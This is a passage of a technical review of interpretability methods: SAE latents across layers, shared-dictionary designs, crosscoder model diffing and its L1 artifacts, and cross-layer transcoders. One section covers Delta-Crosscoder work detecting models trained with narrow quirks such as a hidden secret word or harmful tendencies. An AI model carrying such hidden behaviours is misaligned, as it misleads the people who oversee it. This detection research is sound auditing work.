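As with matching pursuit, some order would appear in almost any data, and the researchers choose the number and sizes of the levels. The order therefore doesn't establish that the model has its own hierarchy, with general concepts first and their special cases later. The first latents are those that reduce the error most, which favours common features as well as general ones. A latent for commas could easily be among the first 128 without being the parent of any other latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nothing in the training guarantees the same latents across runs or levels of sparsity.

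An ordinary SAE has no built-in levels, so it could provide independent support, but checking which latents fire together might give the wrong answer. If "short" has absorbed "starts with S", the two latents never fire together, even though "short" implies "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* suggests looking for signs of absorption in the weights, where the general latent's encoder contains a negative amount of the specific feature and the specific latent's decoder contains some of the general feature. Other causes could produce the same asymmetry. Probes trained on labelled text avoid these problems. They can test directly whether the model's activations contain "starts with S" whenever they contain "short", but only for concepts that someone has already labelled.

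## Do features belong to particular layers?

Most of the dictionaries described so far cover a single layer. Researchers either train a separate dictionary for every layer or train one for a single layer, often about three quarters of the way through the model. Because the dictionaries for layers 11 and 12 are trained separately, a claim that a concept "first appears at layer 12" may mean only that the layer 12 dictionary is the first to have a latent for it.

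### One feature, several latents

Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. Dictionaries trained on different layers can therefore each learn the same direction, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small. A latent at layer 0 fires on words about panic, and each of the next five dictionaries has a latent that fires on almost the same tokens, with correlations of at least 0.97 from one layer to the next. The six latents have unrelated numbers (21891 at layer 0, 19235 at layer 1) and six different automated descriptions. The layer 2 description is about the word "panic", and the layer 4 description is about urgency or crisis. Someone who read only the descriptions might conclude that GPT-2 changes a panic feature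 into an urgency feature between those layers.

More than half of the latents at each layer had no match in the neighbouring layer at a correlation cut-off of 0.95, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features that the model later drops. They also projected the next dictionary's reconstruction error onto each missing latent's direction to check whether the latents were hidden in that error, and found no sign of them.

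This doesn't show that GPT-2 removed the features. If the next dictionary describes the same direction with two narrower latents, the error is small and neither latent matches the old one. Projecting the activation instead of the error would test this more directly.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports even fewer matches in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Only 2–3% of latents had a decoder direction that matched one at the adjacent layer. Kendiukhov calls the latents "overwhelmingly layer-specific" and concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer.

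To interpret such a number, we need to know how well two dictionaries trained on the same layer match. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two Llama 3 8B dictionaries differing only in random seed shared just 30% of their latents. So even if layers 11 and 12 had identical activations, most latents in their dictionaries might not match.

To estimate roughly how this affects claims about depth, suppose the model represents a feature from layer 8 onwards, and each layer's dictionary has an independent 30% chance of containing a latent for it. There is a $0.7^4 \approx 24\%$ chance that the dictionaries for layers 8 to 11 all miss the feature, making it seem to start at layer 12 or later. On average, it will seem to start about 2.3 layers too late.

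Different random seeds probably don't explain all of Kendiukhov's result. Dictionaries tend to share more latents across seeds when they are smaller or trained on smaller models, and Geneformer's have only 4,608 latents each, so a 2–3% match is very low. Training two dictionaries with different seeds on the same Geneformer layer would show how much of the mismatch comes from seeds.

A feature that starts out weak can also seem to begin at a later layer than it does. If it is weak at layer 8 and the model amplifies it at layer 12, its latent may not be among the k strongest until layer 12. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar ambiguity in crosscoder results, where a feature that seems to form gradually may have formed early and grown.

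The latents that persist across layers may not be the most informative. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the descriptions of latents at neighbouring layers. The similarity between descriptions was 0.68 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.16 for poorly matched pairs. But the pairs with very similar directions were overwhelmingly latents for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Scott", and Heap and colleagues found that such latents also appear in randomised models. In Geneformer, only 3.7% of the layer-0 latents that lasted four to ten layers had a known biological annotation, compared with 59.6% of those that lasted three or fewer.

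### Sharing a dictionary between layers

Researchers can avoid matching latents afterwards by sharing them between layers from the start. This often saves compute or storage too, but each design makes its own assumption about the model:

| Design | What researchers train | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Group-SAE | One dictionary per group of similar layers | A direction keeps its meaning within a group |
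| Multi-layer SAE | One dictionary on every layer's activations | A direction keeps its meaning throughout the model |
| RouteSAE | One dictionary, applied to one layer per token | One layer is enough to describe a token |
| Crosscoder | One set of latents, with separate weights for each layer | A latent is equally active at all layers, though its direction may change |

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, group layers by the angle between their activations on the same token. Their distance is 0 for the same direction and 0.5 for a right angle:

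$$d(x, y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

They average this distance over tokens and merge the closest layers step by step. They use the fewest groups for which the largest distance within a group, averaged over all groups, is below 0.2, or 36 degrees. For the first 11 layers of Pythia-160M, this gives five pairs and one layer on its own. Across three Pythia models, the method reduced compute by 42–54%.

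The borders between the groups depend on the threshold, so they don't necessarily mark stages of processing. With a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.2, Pythia-160M would have five groups, and layer 2 would join layers 0 and 1. The groups were also only slightly better than evenly spaced ones. In Pythia-160M, they left 10.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.4% for evenly spaced groups.

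The borders may also create false peaks. Ghilardi and colleagues found that latents active at the first or last layer of a group tend to be more specific to that layer. The grouping is a simpler explanation for this than a real difference in those layers, although both are possible. If a feature grows steadily until layer 6 and the group ends at layer 4, the latent will be most active at layer 4 because the dictionary doesn't cover layers 5 and 6.

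Ghilardi and colleagues could test this with their existing dictionaries, which they trained for every possible number of groups. In Pythia-160M, layers 2 and 3 are in the middle of a group when there are two groups, but a border separates them when there are three. If more latents peak at these layers with three groups, the border is probably the cause.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single TopK dictionary on all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. For the same number of tokens, this takes about as much compute as training one dictionary per layer, but it leaves only one dictionary to store and interpret, and no latents to match across layers.

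One study measured how far each latent spreads across layers by weighting the layer numbers by the latent's activation at each layer and taking the variance. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for one latent was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together, so latents were typically active at many depths. But on a single token, the variance was about 1–10% of the latent's variance across tokens. For example, a latent might be active around layer 3 on one token and around layer 9 on another. If the model works this way too, the layer where a feature appears depends on the token.

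A latent can be active at several layers per token and still have a share of 1–10%. In a 24-layer model, if a latent's activity is spread evenly over all layers, the variance of the layer at which it is active is about 48. If it were equally active at five neighbouring layers on each token, the variance per token would be 2, or 4% of 48. More direct evidence comes from the example prompt that Lawson and colleagues plotted, where most latents were active at a single layer.

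The dictionary may also make features seem shorter-lived than they are. If the model gradually rotates a feature's direction, different latents will represent it at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a learned linear transformation that makes each layer's activations more like those of the final layer. Individual latents were then active at more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The tuned lens does not correct for the effect of TopK. If k is 32, a latent that ranks 32nd at one layer and 33rd at the next will switch off, even if the feature has hardly changed.

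### Letting a router choose the layer

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RouteSAE, which has a router like a Switch SAE's but uses it to choose among layers instead of experts. RouteSAE covers layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B. Applying its encoder of 16,384 latents to one layer takes about 34 million multiplications per token, and choosing the layer adds only about 18,000. A crosscoder would need an encoder for each of the nine layers.

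The router adds up the activations $x_i$ from all nine layers, computes a probability for each layer, and picks the layer $i^*$ with the highest one. RouteSAE then multiplies that layer's activation by its probability:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_{router}\sum_i x_i\Big), \qquad x_{route} = p_{i^*}\,x_{i^*}$$

A TopK dictionary reconstructs this scaled activation, and training minimizes the error

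$$\mathcal{L} = \|x_{route} - \hat{x}_{route}\|_2^2$$

A Switch SAE scales only the reconstruction, so an unsure router increases the error. In RouteSAE the target shrinks as well. Suppose the dictionary's offset is zero. Multiplying the activation by $p_{i^*}$ then multiplies every latent's score by the same amount, so the same k latents win and the reconstruction shrinks in proportion. If $E_{i^*}$ is the squared error on the unscaled activation, the loss is

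$$\mathcal{L} = p_{i^*}^2\,E_{i^*}$$

With a nonzero offset, this holds only approximately. For the same quality of reconstruction, the loss is about 20 times as large when the router chooses a layer with probability 0.9 as when it chooses one with probability 0.2, because $0.9^2/0.2^2 \approx 20$. A worse reconstruction can therefore have a lower loss. If layer 4 has an unscaled error of 0.10 and layer 10 has one of 0.15, choosing layer 4 with probability 0.9 gives a loss of 0.081, while choosing layer 10 with probability 0.2 gives 0.006.

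Training should therefore lower the probability of whichever layer the router picks. Softmax gives the lost probability to the other layers, and when one of them takes the lead, training lowers its probability in turn. This should drive all nine probabilities towards 1/9, where the loss is 81 times smaller than at a probability of 1. The downward pressure is stronger when the unscaled error is large, so the layer that wins narrowly will tend to be one that is easy to reconstruct.

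This is an inference from the published equations. Shi and colleagues don't report it, and some of their results don't fit it neatly. On average, the router put more weight on the shallowest and deepest of the nine layers than on those between. They also found that deeper layers are harder to reconstruct, so if the router selected layers only for ease of reconstruction, it should have given the shallow ones more weight. But average weights don't show how much probability the router gives the chosen layer for a single token. Publishing the distribution of $p_{i^*}$ would settle whether the probabilities are close to 1/9.

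Shi and colleagues describe $p_i$ as the likelihood that activation strength peaks at layer $i$. Nothing in the loss compares a latent's strength at different layers, so the router isn't directly trained to find the peak. The router also chooses one layer per token for all active latents. Shi and colleagues report that a latent for the Olympics peaks in shallow layers and one for "do everything possible" in deep layers. If both features were present on one token, the router could not choose the right layer for both. A better way to find a latent's peak would be to run the encoder on all nine unscaled activations and compare the latent's strength, although this would still assume that its direction is the same at every layer.

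According to the paper's limitations section, the router's layer weights also depend on the dictionary's width and on k. Neither setting changes anything in Llama, so there is reason to doubt that these weights describe the model.

RouteSAE may still produce good latents. Shi and colleagues report that, with 64 active latents, it had 22.5% more interpretable latents than the baseline SAEs and a 22.3% higher interpretability score. The baselines were trained only on layer 11, so the comparison combines the effect of the router with the effect of training on several layers.

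A version of RouteSAE that picked layers at random helps separate the effect of using several layers from that of the learned router. It sometimes yielded a larger number of interpretable latents than RouteSAE, though that number fell faster as more latents were active. Its interpretability scores were higher than those of every single-layer SAE but lower than RouteSAE's. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from using several layers. The learned router also contributes, since random routing preserved the model's predictions less well as well as scoring lower on interpretability.

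The count of interpretable latents includes only those whose activations exceed 15. Shi and colleagues suspect that this fixed threshold is too high for their crosscoder, which had only about 200 such latents, compared with over 4,000 for RouteSAE. Multiplying the input by a small probability would also shrink RouteSAE's activations, so its high count is weak evidence that the probabilities were not very small. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers normalized the activations and whether they kept the scaling when they counted.

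### Latents that write to eight layers and read from two

A crosscoder sums encoder outputs from all its layers to get one activation per latent, then uses a separate decoder for each layer. It has as many weights as a full set of single-layer SAEs. Researchers often judge which layers a latent belongs to by the norms (lengths) of its decoder vectors. If the norms are similar across layers, the latent seems to represent a feature that spans many layers.

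Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, compared this with what makes a latent fire. They used crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models and calculated two versions of one score:

$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell s_\ell}{\max_\ell s_\ell}$$

For norm coherence, $s_\ell$ is the decoder norm at layer $\ell$. For functional coherence, $s_\ell$ is the average relative change in the latent's activation caused by setting layer $\ell$'s input to zero. Both scores run from 1 (one layer) to 8 (all layers equally). If removing one layer changes a latent's activation by 90% and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, its functional coherence is $(0.9 + 0.7)/0.9 \approx 1.8$, regardless of how evenly its decoder norms are spread across layers.

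For Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7, but average functional coherence was about 2. The typical latent writes to all eight layers, although just one or two layers determine whether it fires.

Demou and colleagues treat this as a failure to learn features that span layers, but a functional coherence of 2 doesn't show that a feature exists at only two layers. A feature that simply persists across all eight layers would give the same two numbers, because the decoder has to write it at every layer to reconstruct them, while the encoder can detect it from any one. Their interpretation makes sense for features that several layers build together, since the encoder would then need to read from more than one.

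Functional coherence also depends on training. A modified crosscoder ties weights across layers and sometimes hides a layer's input during training, but must still reconstruct every layer. Raising the chance of hiding a layer from 0 to 10% on Pythia-410M doubled functional coherence to about 4 and increased reconstruction error by only about 5%. The model was the same, so the number of layers a latent reads from depends largely on how researchers train the crosscoder.

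More coherence isn't always more useful, either. On Gemma 2 2B, the version that never hid a layer had an average F1 score of 81.9 on classification tasks, against 73.0 with a 5% chance of hiding each layer and 51.2 for a standard crosscoder. On the other hand, the latents with high functional coherence fired on groups of related words such as US states, and those with low coherence fired on digits or punctuation. (These results come from one training run per version.)

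Decoder norms can also make a feature seem to exist at an early layer before the model has computed it. Barez and colleagues distinguish causal crosscoders, which can't use later layers to reconstruct earlier ones, from acausal ones, which can. Demou and colleagues tested acausal crosscoders, which on Gemma cover layers 9 to 16. A latent can therefore fire because of something the model computes at layer 16 and still write to layer 9. Writing there lowers the reconstruction error if anything at layer 9 tends to occur with the later feature.

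Researchers still use the norms to locate latents. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) uses them on models with several parallel residual streams and finds that most latents concentrate in one stream at a time. Separate measurements of what the model reads and writes show the same dominant stream, so the norms aren't the only evidence.

### What evidence would locate a feature?

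Saying that a feature belongs to a layer can mean that the layer contains the information, that the layer wrote it, or that the model uses it there. Researchers can test where information is present by training the same kind of probe on the same labels at each layer. If the probe detects a concept at layer 8 but no dictionary latent does until layer 12, the apparent late start comes from the dictionaries. Without labels, researchers can at least train several dictionaries per layer and report how often latents match within a layer as well as between layers.

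To find which layer wrote a feature, they can use the fact that the residual stream is a running sum. If $d$ is the feature's direction and $x_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, then layer 12 added

$$d\cdot x_{12} - d\cdot x_{11}$$

along that direction. A large increase at layer 12 and almost none before it would be good evidence that layer 12 wrote the feature, provided that the direction stays fixed. *ReSAE* (2026) allows for changing directions. It uses linear regression to predict one layer's activation from an earlier layer's, and so separates what the model carried forward from what is new. However, anything new that happens to be predictable from the earlier layer would count as carried forward.

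To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the model's activations. Kendiukhov removed 50 latents, one at a time, at layer 11 of Geneformer. For a typical latent, the output changed 2.36 times as much for genes that matched its annotation as for other genes. Later layers therefore use this information, but it may have been in the residual stream long before layer 11, and removing it at layer 8 might have had the same effect. Researchers could test whether layers 9 to 11 need a direction by removing it after layer 8 and restoring it just before layer 12. If the output stays the same, those layers don't need it.

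## Can a cheap comparison of two models invent differences between them?

A crosscoder can also span two models instead of several layers. Researchers usually compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the chat model that developers made from it by further training (fine-tuning) on conversations. Matching latents between two separate dictionaries would produce many false differences, since even dictionaries that differ only in their random seed can have mostly different latents.

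A crosscoder needs no matching. As with layers, each latent has a single activation $z_j$, here computed from both models' activations on the same token, and a separate decoder vector for each model:

$$\hat{x}^{base} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{x}^{chat} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

If fine-tuning created a feature that the base model lacks, its latent should have a long chat vector and a base vector of length zero. Researchers therefore hoped to see what fine-tuning had added by comparing the two lengths. But the training loss also affects the lengths, and its original version makes many shared features look new.

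### Three clean groups

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^{base}-\hat{x}^{base}\|_2^2 + \|x^{chat}-\hat{x}^{chat}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\big(\|d_j^{base}\|_2 + \|d_j^{chat}\|_2\big)$$

The last term is an L1 penalty on the latents' total strength. It stands in for the number of active latents, with each one counted once for every model it writes to. Gradient training can't lower that count gradually, because it changes in jumps.

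To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{chat}\|_2 - \|d_j^{base}\|_2}{\max(\|d_j^{chat}\|_2,\ \|d_j^{base}\|_2)}\right)$$

This relative norm is 0 if the latent writes only to the base model, 1 if it writes only to the chat model, and 0.5 if the lengths are equal. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into "three obvious groups": base-only, shared and chat-only. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, and the researchers could not readily interpret most of them.

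The clean separation depends on how the penalty combines the two lengths. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that no exclusive latents appear if the penalty uses the length of the two decoder vectors concatenated into one. Suppose the chat vector has length 2 and the base vector has length 0.1. Shortening the base vector slightly reduces the sum of the lengths by the same amount, but reduces the length of the concatenated vector by only about a twentieth as much. A penalty that sums the lengths therefore keeps pushing a short vector all the way to zero.

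That makes the groups suspect but doesn't prove them false. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also built synthetic activations with planted shared and exclusive features, and the crosscoder again produced three groups. Real exclusive features can create this pattern, so the question is how many latents in the outer groups match such a feature.

### Complete shrinkage

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can turn a shared feature into a chat-only latent. The first is "complete shrinkage".

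Suppose a feature has strength 3 in the chat model and strength 1 in the base model whenever it occurs, and $\lambda = 2$. Let $s_c$ and $s_b$ be the amounts that the latent writes to the chat and base models. The loss on such a token is

$$(3 - s_c)^2 + (1 - s_b)^2 + 2\,(s_c + s_b)$$

As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty lowers each amount by $\lambda/2$, here 1. The minimum is at $s_c = 2$ and $s_b = 0$, so the relative norm is 1 and the feature seems to be absent from the base model. Without the penalty, the relative norm would be 0.83, below the 0.9 to 1 range that Minder and colleagues count as chat-only.

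L1 shrinkage is well established in ordinary SAEs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that it gets worse as the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ increases. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured it by keeping the same latents active on each input and re-optimizing only their strengths. On average, the strengths rose by nearly a quarter in an L1 dictionary and did not change in a TopK dictionary. In a study of one model, shrinkage mostly means that the activations are too small, but in a comparison of two models, it can make a feature appear to be missing from one of them.

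*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a repair for SAEs that might help here. After training, the repair freezes the encoder and fine-tunes the decoder and a scale for each latent on reconstruction error alone. In a crosscoder, this should let a base vector grow back from zero. It would not fix the second failure, in which other latents already reconstruct the feature.

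### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses separate latents for each model to represent a feature that both models have. Suppose both models represent sarcasm with the same direction and a strength of 1, but not always on the same tokens. Out of 100 tokens, both models represent it on 60, only the chat model on 20, and only the base model on the other 20.

An accurate crosscoder would have a shared latent that fires on 60 tokens, plus a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire on 20 each. With decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) is $60 \times 2 + 20 + 20 = 160$. If the crosscoder dropped the shared latent, the other two would each fire on 80 tokens, giving the same reconstructions and again a penalty of 160. The loss is therefore equal for both solutions, but the second frees a latent to represent something else. Someone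 looking at its chat-only latent would think that fine-tuning had introduced sarcasm, although the models differ on only a quarter of the tokens where it fires.

Counting active latents distinguishes the two solutions, because the accurate one uses 100 activations in total and the decoupled one uses 160. BatchTopK limits this count directly, so it should favour the shared latent as long as the dictionary has room for all three latents. It also doesn't penalise the lengths of the decoder vectors, so it should reduce complete shrinkage.

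Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents in an L1 crosscoder whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models use the same direction on different text. This is a real difference, though not a new feature. Similarly, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested synthetic features that existed in both models but rarely occurred together, and the crosscoder represented them as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model. This may partly explain why their crosscoders for real models also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for each model.

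### Checking a latent against the other model

Minder and colleagues' test, Latent Scaling, ignores the base decoder vector and asks how well the chat vector would fit the base model's activations. For each latent, it finds the multiplier that gives the smallest squared error over many tokens:

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta\, z_j(i)\, d_j^{chat} - x^{base}(i)\big\|_2^2$$

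The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{chat}$. The ratio $\beta_j^{base}/\beta_j^{chat}$ is near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. Using a ratio helps because a latent's direction may overlap with unrelated features.

To tell the two failures apart, they calculate the ratio for two other targets:

- The error ratio uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high if the base model contains the feature but nothing reconstructs it, as in complete shrinkage.
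- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions. It is high if other latents supply the feature to the base model, as in latent decoupling.

In the shrinkage example, the remainder contains 1 unit of the feature in the base model and 3 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.33 and the reconstruction ratio is 0. In the sarcasm example, the error ratio is 0 but the reconstruction ratio is 0.75 because the base-only latent also fires on 60 of the 80 tokens.

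Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both examples fail this test. The thresholds allow some overlap, so a latent could still pass if the base model represented its feature on 40% of the tokens where it fires. The test took about six hours per crosscoder on an H100 GPU, while training a crosscoder took ten hours on an older A100.

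### What happened on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, and they used the same training mixture of web text and conversations.

| Group | Relative norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
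| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only, but ratio above 0.6 | 0.9–1 | 2,132 | 1 |

Changing the sparsity rule removed 96% of the chat-only latents, although the models being compared stayed the same. By the lenient cut-off in the last row, 67% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were false. Only 982 of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had both ratios below 0.6, so at most 31% could pass the stricter thresholds.

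The 134 chat-only latents under BatchTopK are probably an incomplete list of what changed. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 latents with both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 for L1. Most of the 979 must have had a relative norm below the 0.9 cut-off, so the choice of cut-off strongly affects how many differences a researcher reports.

L1 also produced many false latents in four other pairs of models, including one fine-tuned on medical text and one trained further on reasoning. Across all five pairs, 49.5–98.3% of its apparently new latents were false by the lenient cut-off, compared with 0–13.4% for BatchTopK. Later work such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK because the L1 penalty can make shared features look specific to one model.

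Latent Scaling only tests whether a direction is present in the base model's activations. To check which latents matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat-side contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical.

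The 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm in each crosscoder were split in half by that norm. With BatchTopK, adding the top half reduced the gap to the chat model by 50% on the second to tenth tokens of each response, compared with 6% for the bottom half. With L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead gave nearly the same result as BatchTopK.

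When the researchers added all the latents, both crosscoders closed the same share of the gap, 78% on early tokens and 59% over full responses. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful latents, but the relative norm did not identify them.

Many of the BatchTopK chat-only latents have clear meanings. One fires when the user states something false, and another fires when the user requests harmful instructions. When the researchers added the harmful-request latent to the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the chat model first refused and then gave some general information. This result is good evidence that the chat model uses that direction, but weaker evidence that the base model lacks it.

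About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mostly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations on those markers and the base model's everywhere else did as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. The number of differences found therefore also depends on how researchers format the text. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes an L1 crosscoder for the same models that didn't use the official markers. Only 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' version. Its smaller dictionary may also have contributed to the lower share.

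### When the comparison hides differences

By relative norm, the BatchTopK crosscoders had no latents exclusive to the medical or the reasoning model. In the medical comparison, Latent Scaling found 13 that the norm had missed, with both ratios below 0.2, which is low enough to count as specific to the medical model. In the reasoning comparison, no latents met that threshold, and only two had both ratios below 0.4. Further training may well have changed more than this, because BatchTopK crosscoders favour shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a crosscoder favours a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, over an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model, even if the exclusive latent is the one a researcher is looking for.

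They tried removing the bias toward shared latents by selecting the top latents separately for each model. The crosscoder then had more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more chat-specific latents than before. In this experiment, the bias, which can hide real differences, also prevented false ones.

Limited width makes the bias worse. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in real models fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated text. They reproduced the higher firing rates with 700 planted features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to account for many activations in its one model to lower the loss as much as a shared latent would, so training combines several features in it.

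*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes a simpler tool that avoids this competition, an SAE trained on the chat activation minus the base activation at each token. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with 2,304 latents still closed 82%, and its encoder needs 1/64 as many multiplications as the crosscoder's. Dumas and colleagues now doubt that crosscoders should be the default method for such comparisons.

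Subtracting one model's activations from the other's can't distinguish a feature that rises from 1 to 3 from one that rises from 0 to 2, so Dumas and colleagues still used Latent Scaling to find chat-specific latents. Subtraction also requires the two models' activations to have the same length and corresponding entries, as they usually do after fine-tuning. A crosscoder doesn't require this, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses one to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model.

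Minder and colleagues list further limits of their results. They studied only the middle layers of small models and concentrated on chat-only latents. They also found that the crosscoders' reconstruction errors still contain much of what makes the chat model behave differently. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now fires on different text.

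### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

The preference for shared latents matters most when fine-tuning changes very little. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that researchers had given a narrow quirk, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word to hide, or harmful tendencies learned from bad medical advice. These quirks change behaviour a lot but add little to the reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder uses most of its active latents to represent what the models share.

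Delta-Crosscoder keeps BatchTopK and makes three changes:

1. It designates 20% of the latents as shared and gives the other 80% a separate, smaller limit on how many can be active.
2. It adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations, which only the non-shared latents may reconstruct. If $N$ is the set of non-shared latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \Big\|(x^{ft} - x^{base}) - \sum_{j \in N} z_j\,(d_j^{ft} - d_j^{base})\Big\|_2^2$$

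3. It includes text that brings out the difference. The base model answers 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then read all the answers.

For each quirk, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms and added or subtracted their directions while the model generated text. They found a latent connected to the quirk in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents but no difference loss found one in six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one version). The result was weakest for a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, where changing the latent had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about preferences.

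A tool designed to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used a version of the relative norm that divides one length by the sum of both, so equal lengths give 0.5. All the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect on behaviour.

This result is reassuring, but identical copies are an easy case. Their activations are the same on every token, so the difference loss directly rewards equal decoder vectors. Two copies fine-tuned on the same data in a different order would be a harder test, because their activations would differ without any intended difference in behaviour. Training an L1 crosscoder on the identical copies would also be informative. Latent decoupling does not increase the loss in that case, and any exclusive latents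 would have to come from the tool.

The paper's claim of "0% method-level false positives" does not fill this gap, because it counts a false positive when a method finds no working latent for a quirk, which most people would call a miss. In most of the ten models, only the top-ranked of the three candidates affected the quirk, so the relative norm still selects latents that don't affect it.

The differences in length are also small. In one test without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage. One decoder vector would then be only about 11% longer than the other, and Minder and colleagues would classify the latent as shared. This fits with Kassem and colleagues' result that adding the directions they found to the base model often produced the quirk. The base model could therefore already respond to those directions before fine-tuning.

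## Do cross-layer circuits show the steps the model takes?

A crosscoder describes what several layers contain. To explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers also need to know how features in one layer produce features in the next. They call such a chain of causes and effects a circuit. Cross-layer transcoders are popular for tracing circuits because the resulting circuits are short, but these circuits can leave out steps that the model takes.

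### From transcoders to graphs

In each transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately through thousands of nonlinear neurons. Circuits are difficult to trace with SAE latents because the effect of one latent on another passes through these neurons and changes with the input. A transcoder takes the MLP's input, activates a few latents and predicts the MLP's output. Researchers can use it in place of the MLP to trace effects between latents without going through the neurons.

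A per-layer transcoder predicts only its own layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent also writes to every later layer. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the latent activations at layer $\ell'$, the prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used CLTs to draw attribution graphs for individual prompts. The nodes of each graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the likely next tokens and the CLT's reconstruction errors. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the amount $s$ adds to $t$'s input. These effects are linear because the researchers held attention and normalization fixed at their values on that prompt.

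Holding attention patterns fixed already hides some steps. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter and to latents for text following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct.

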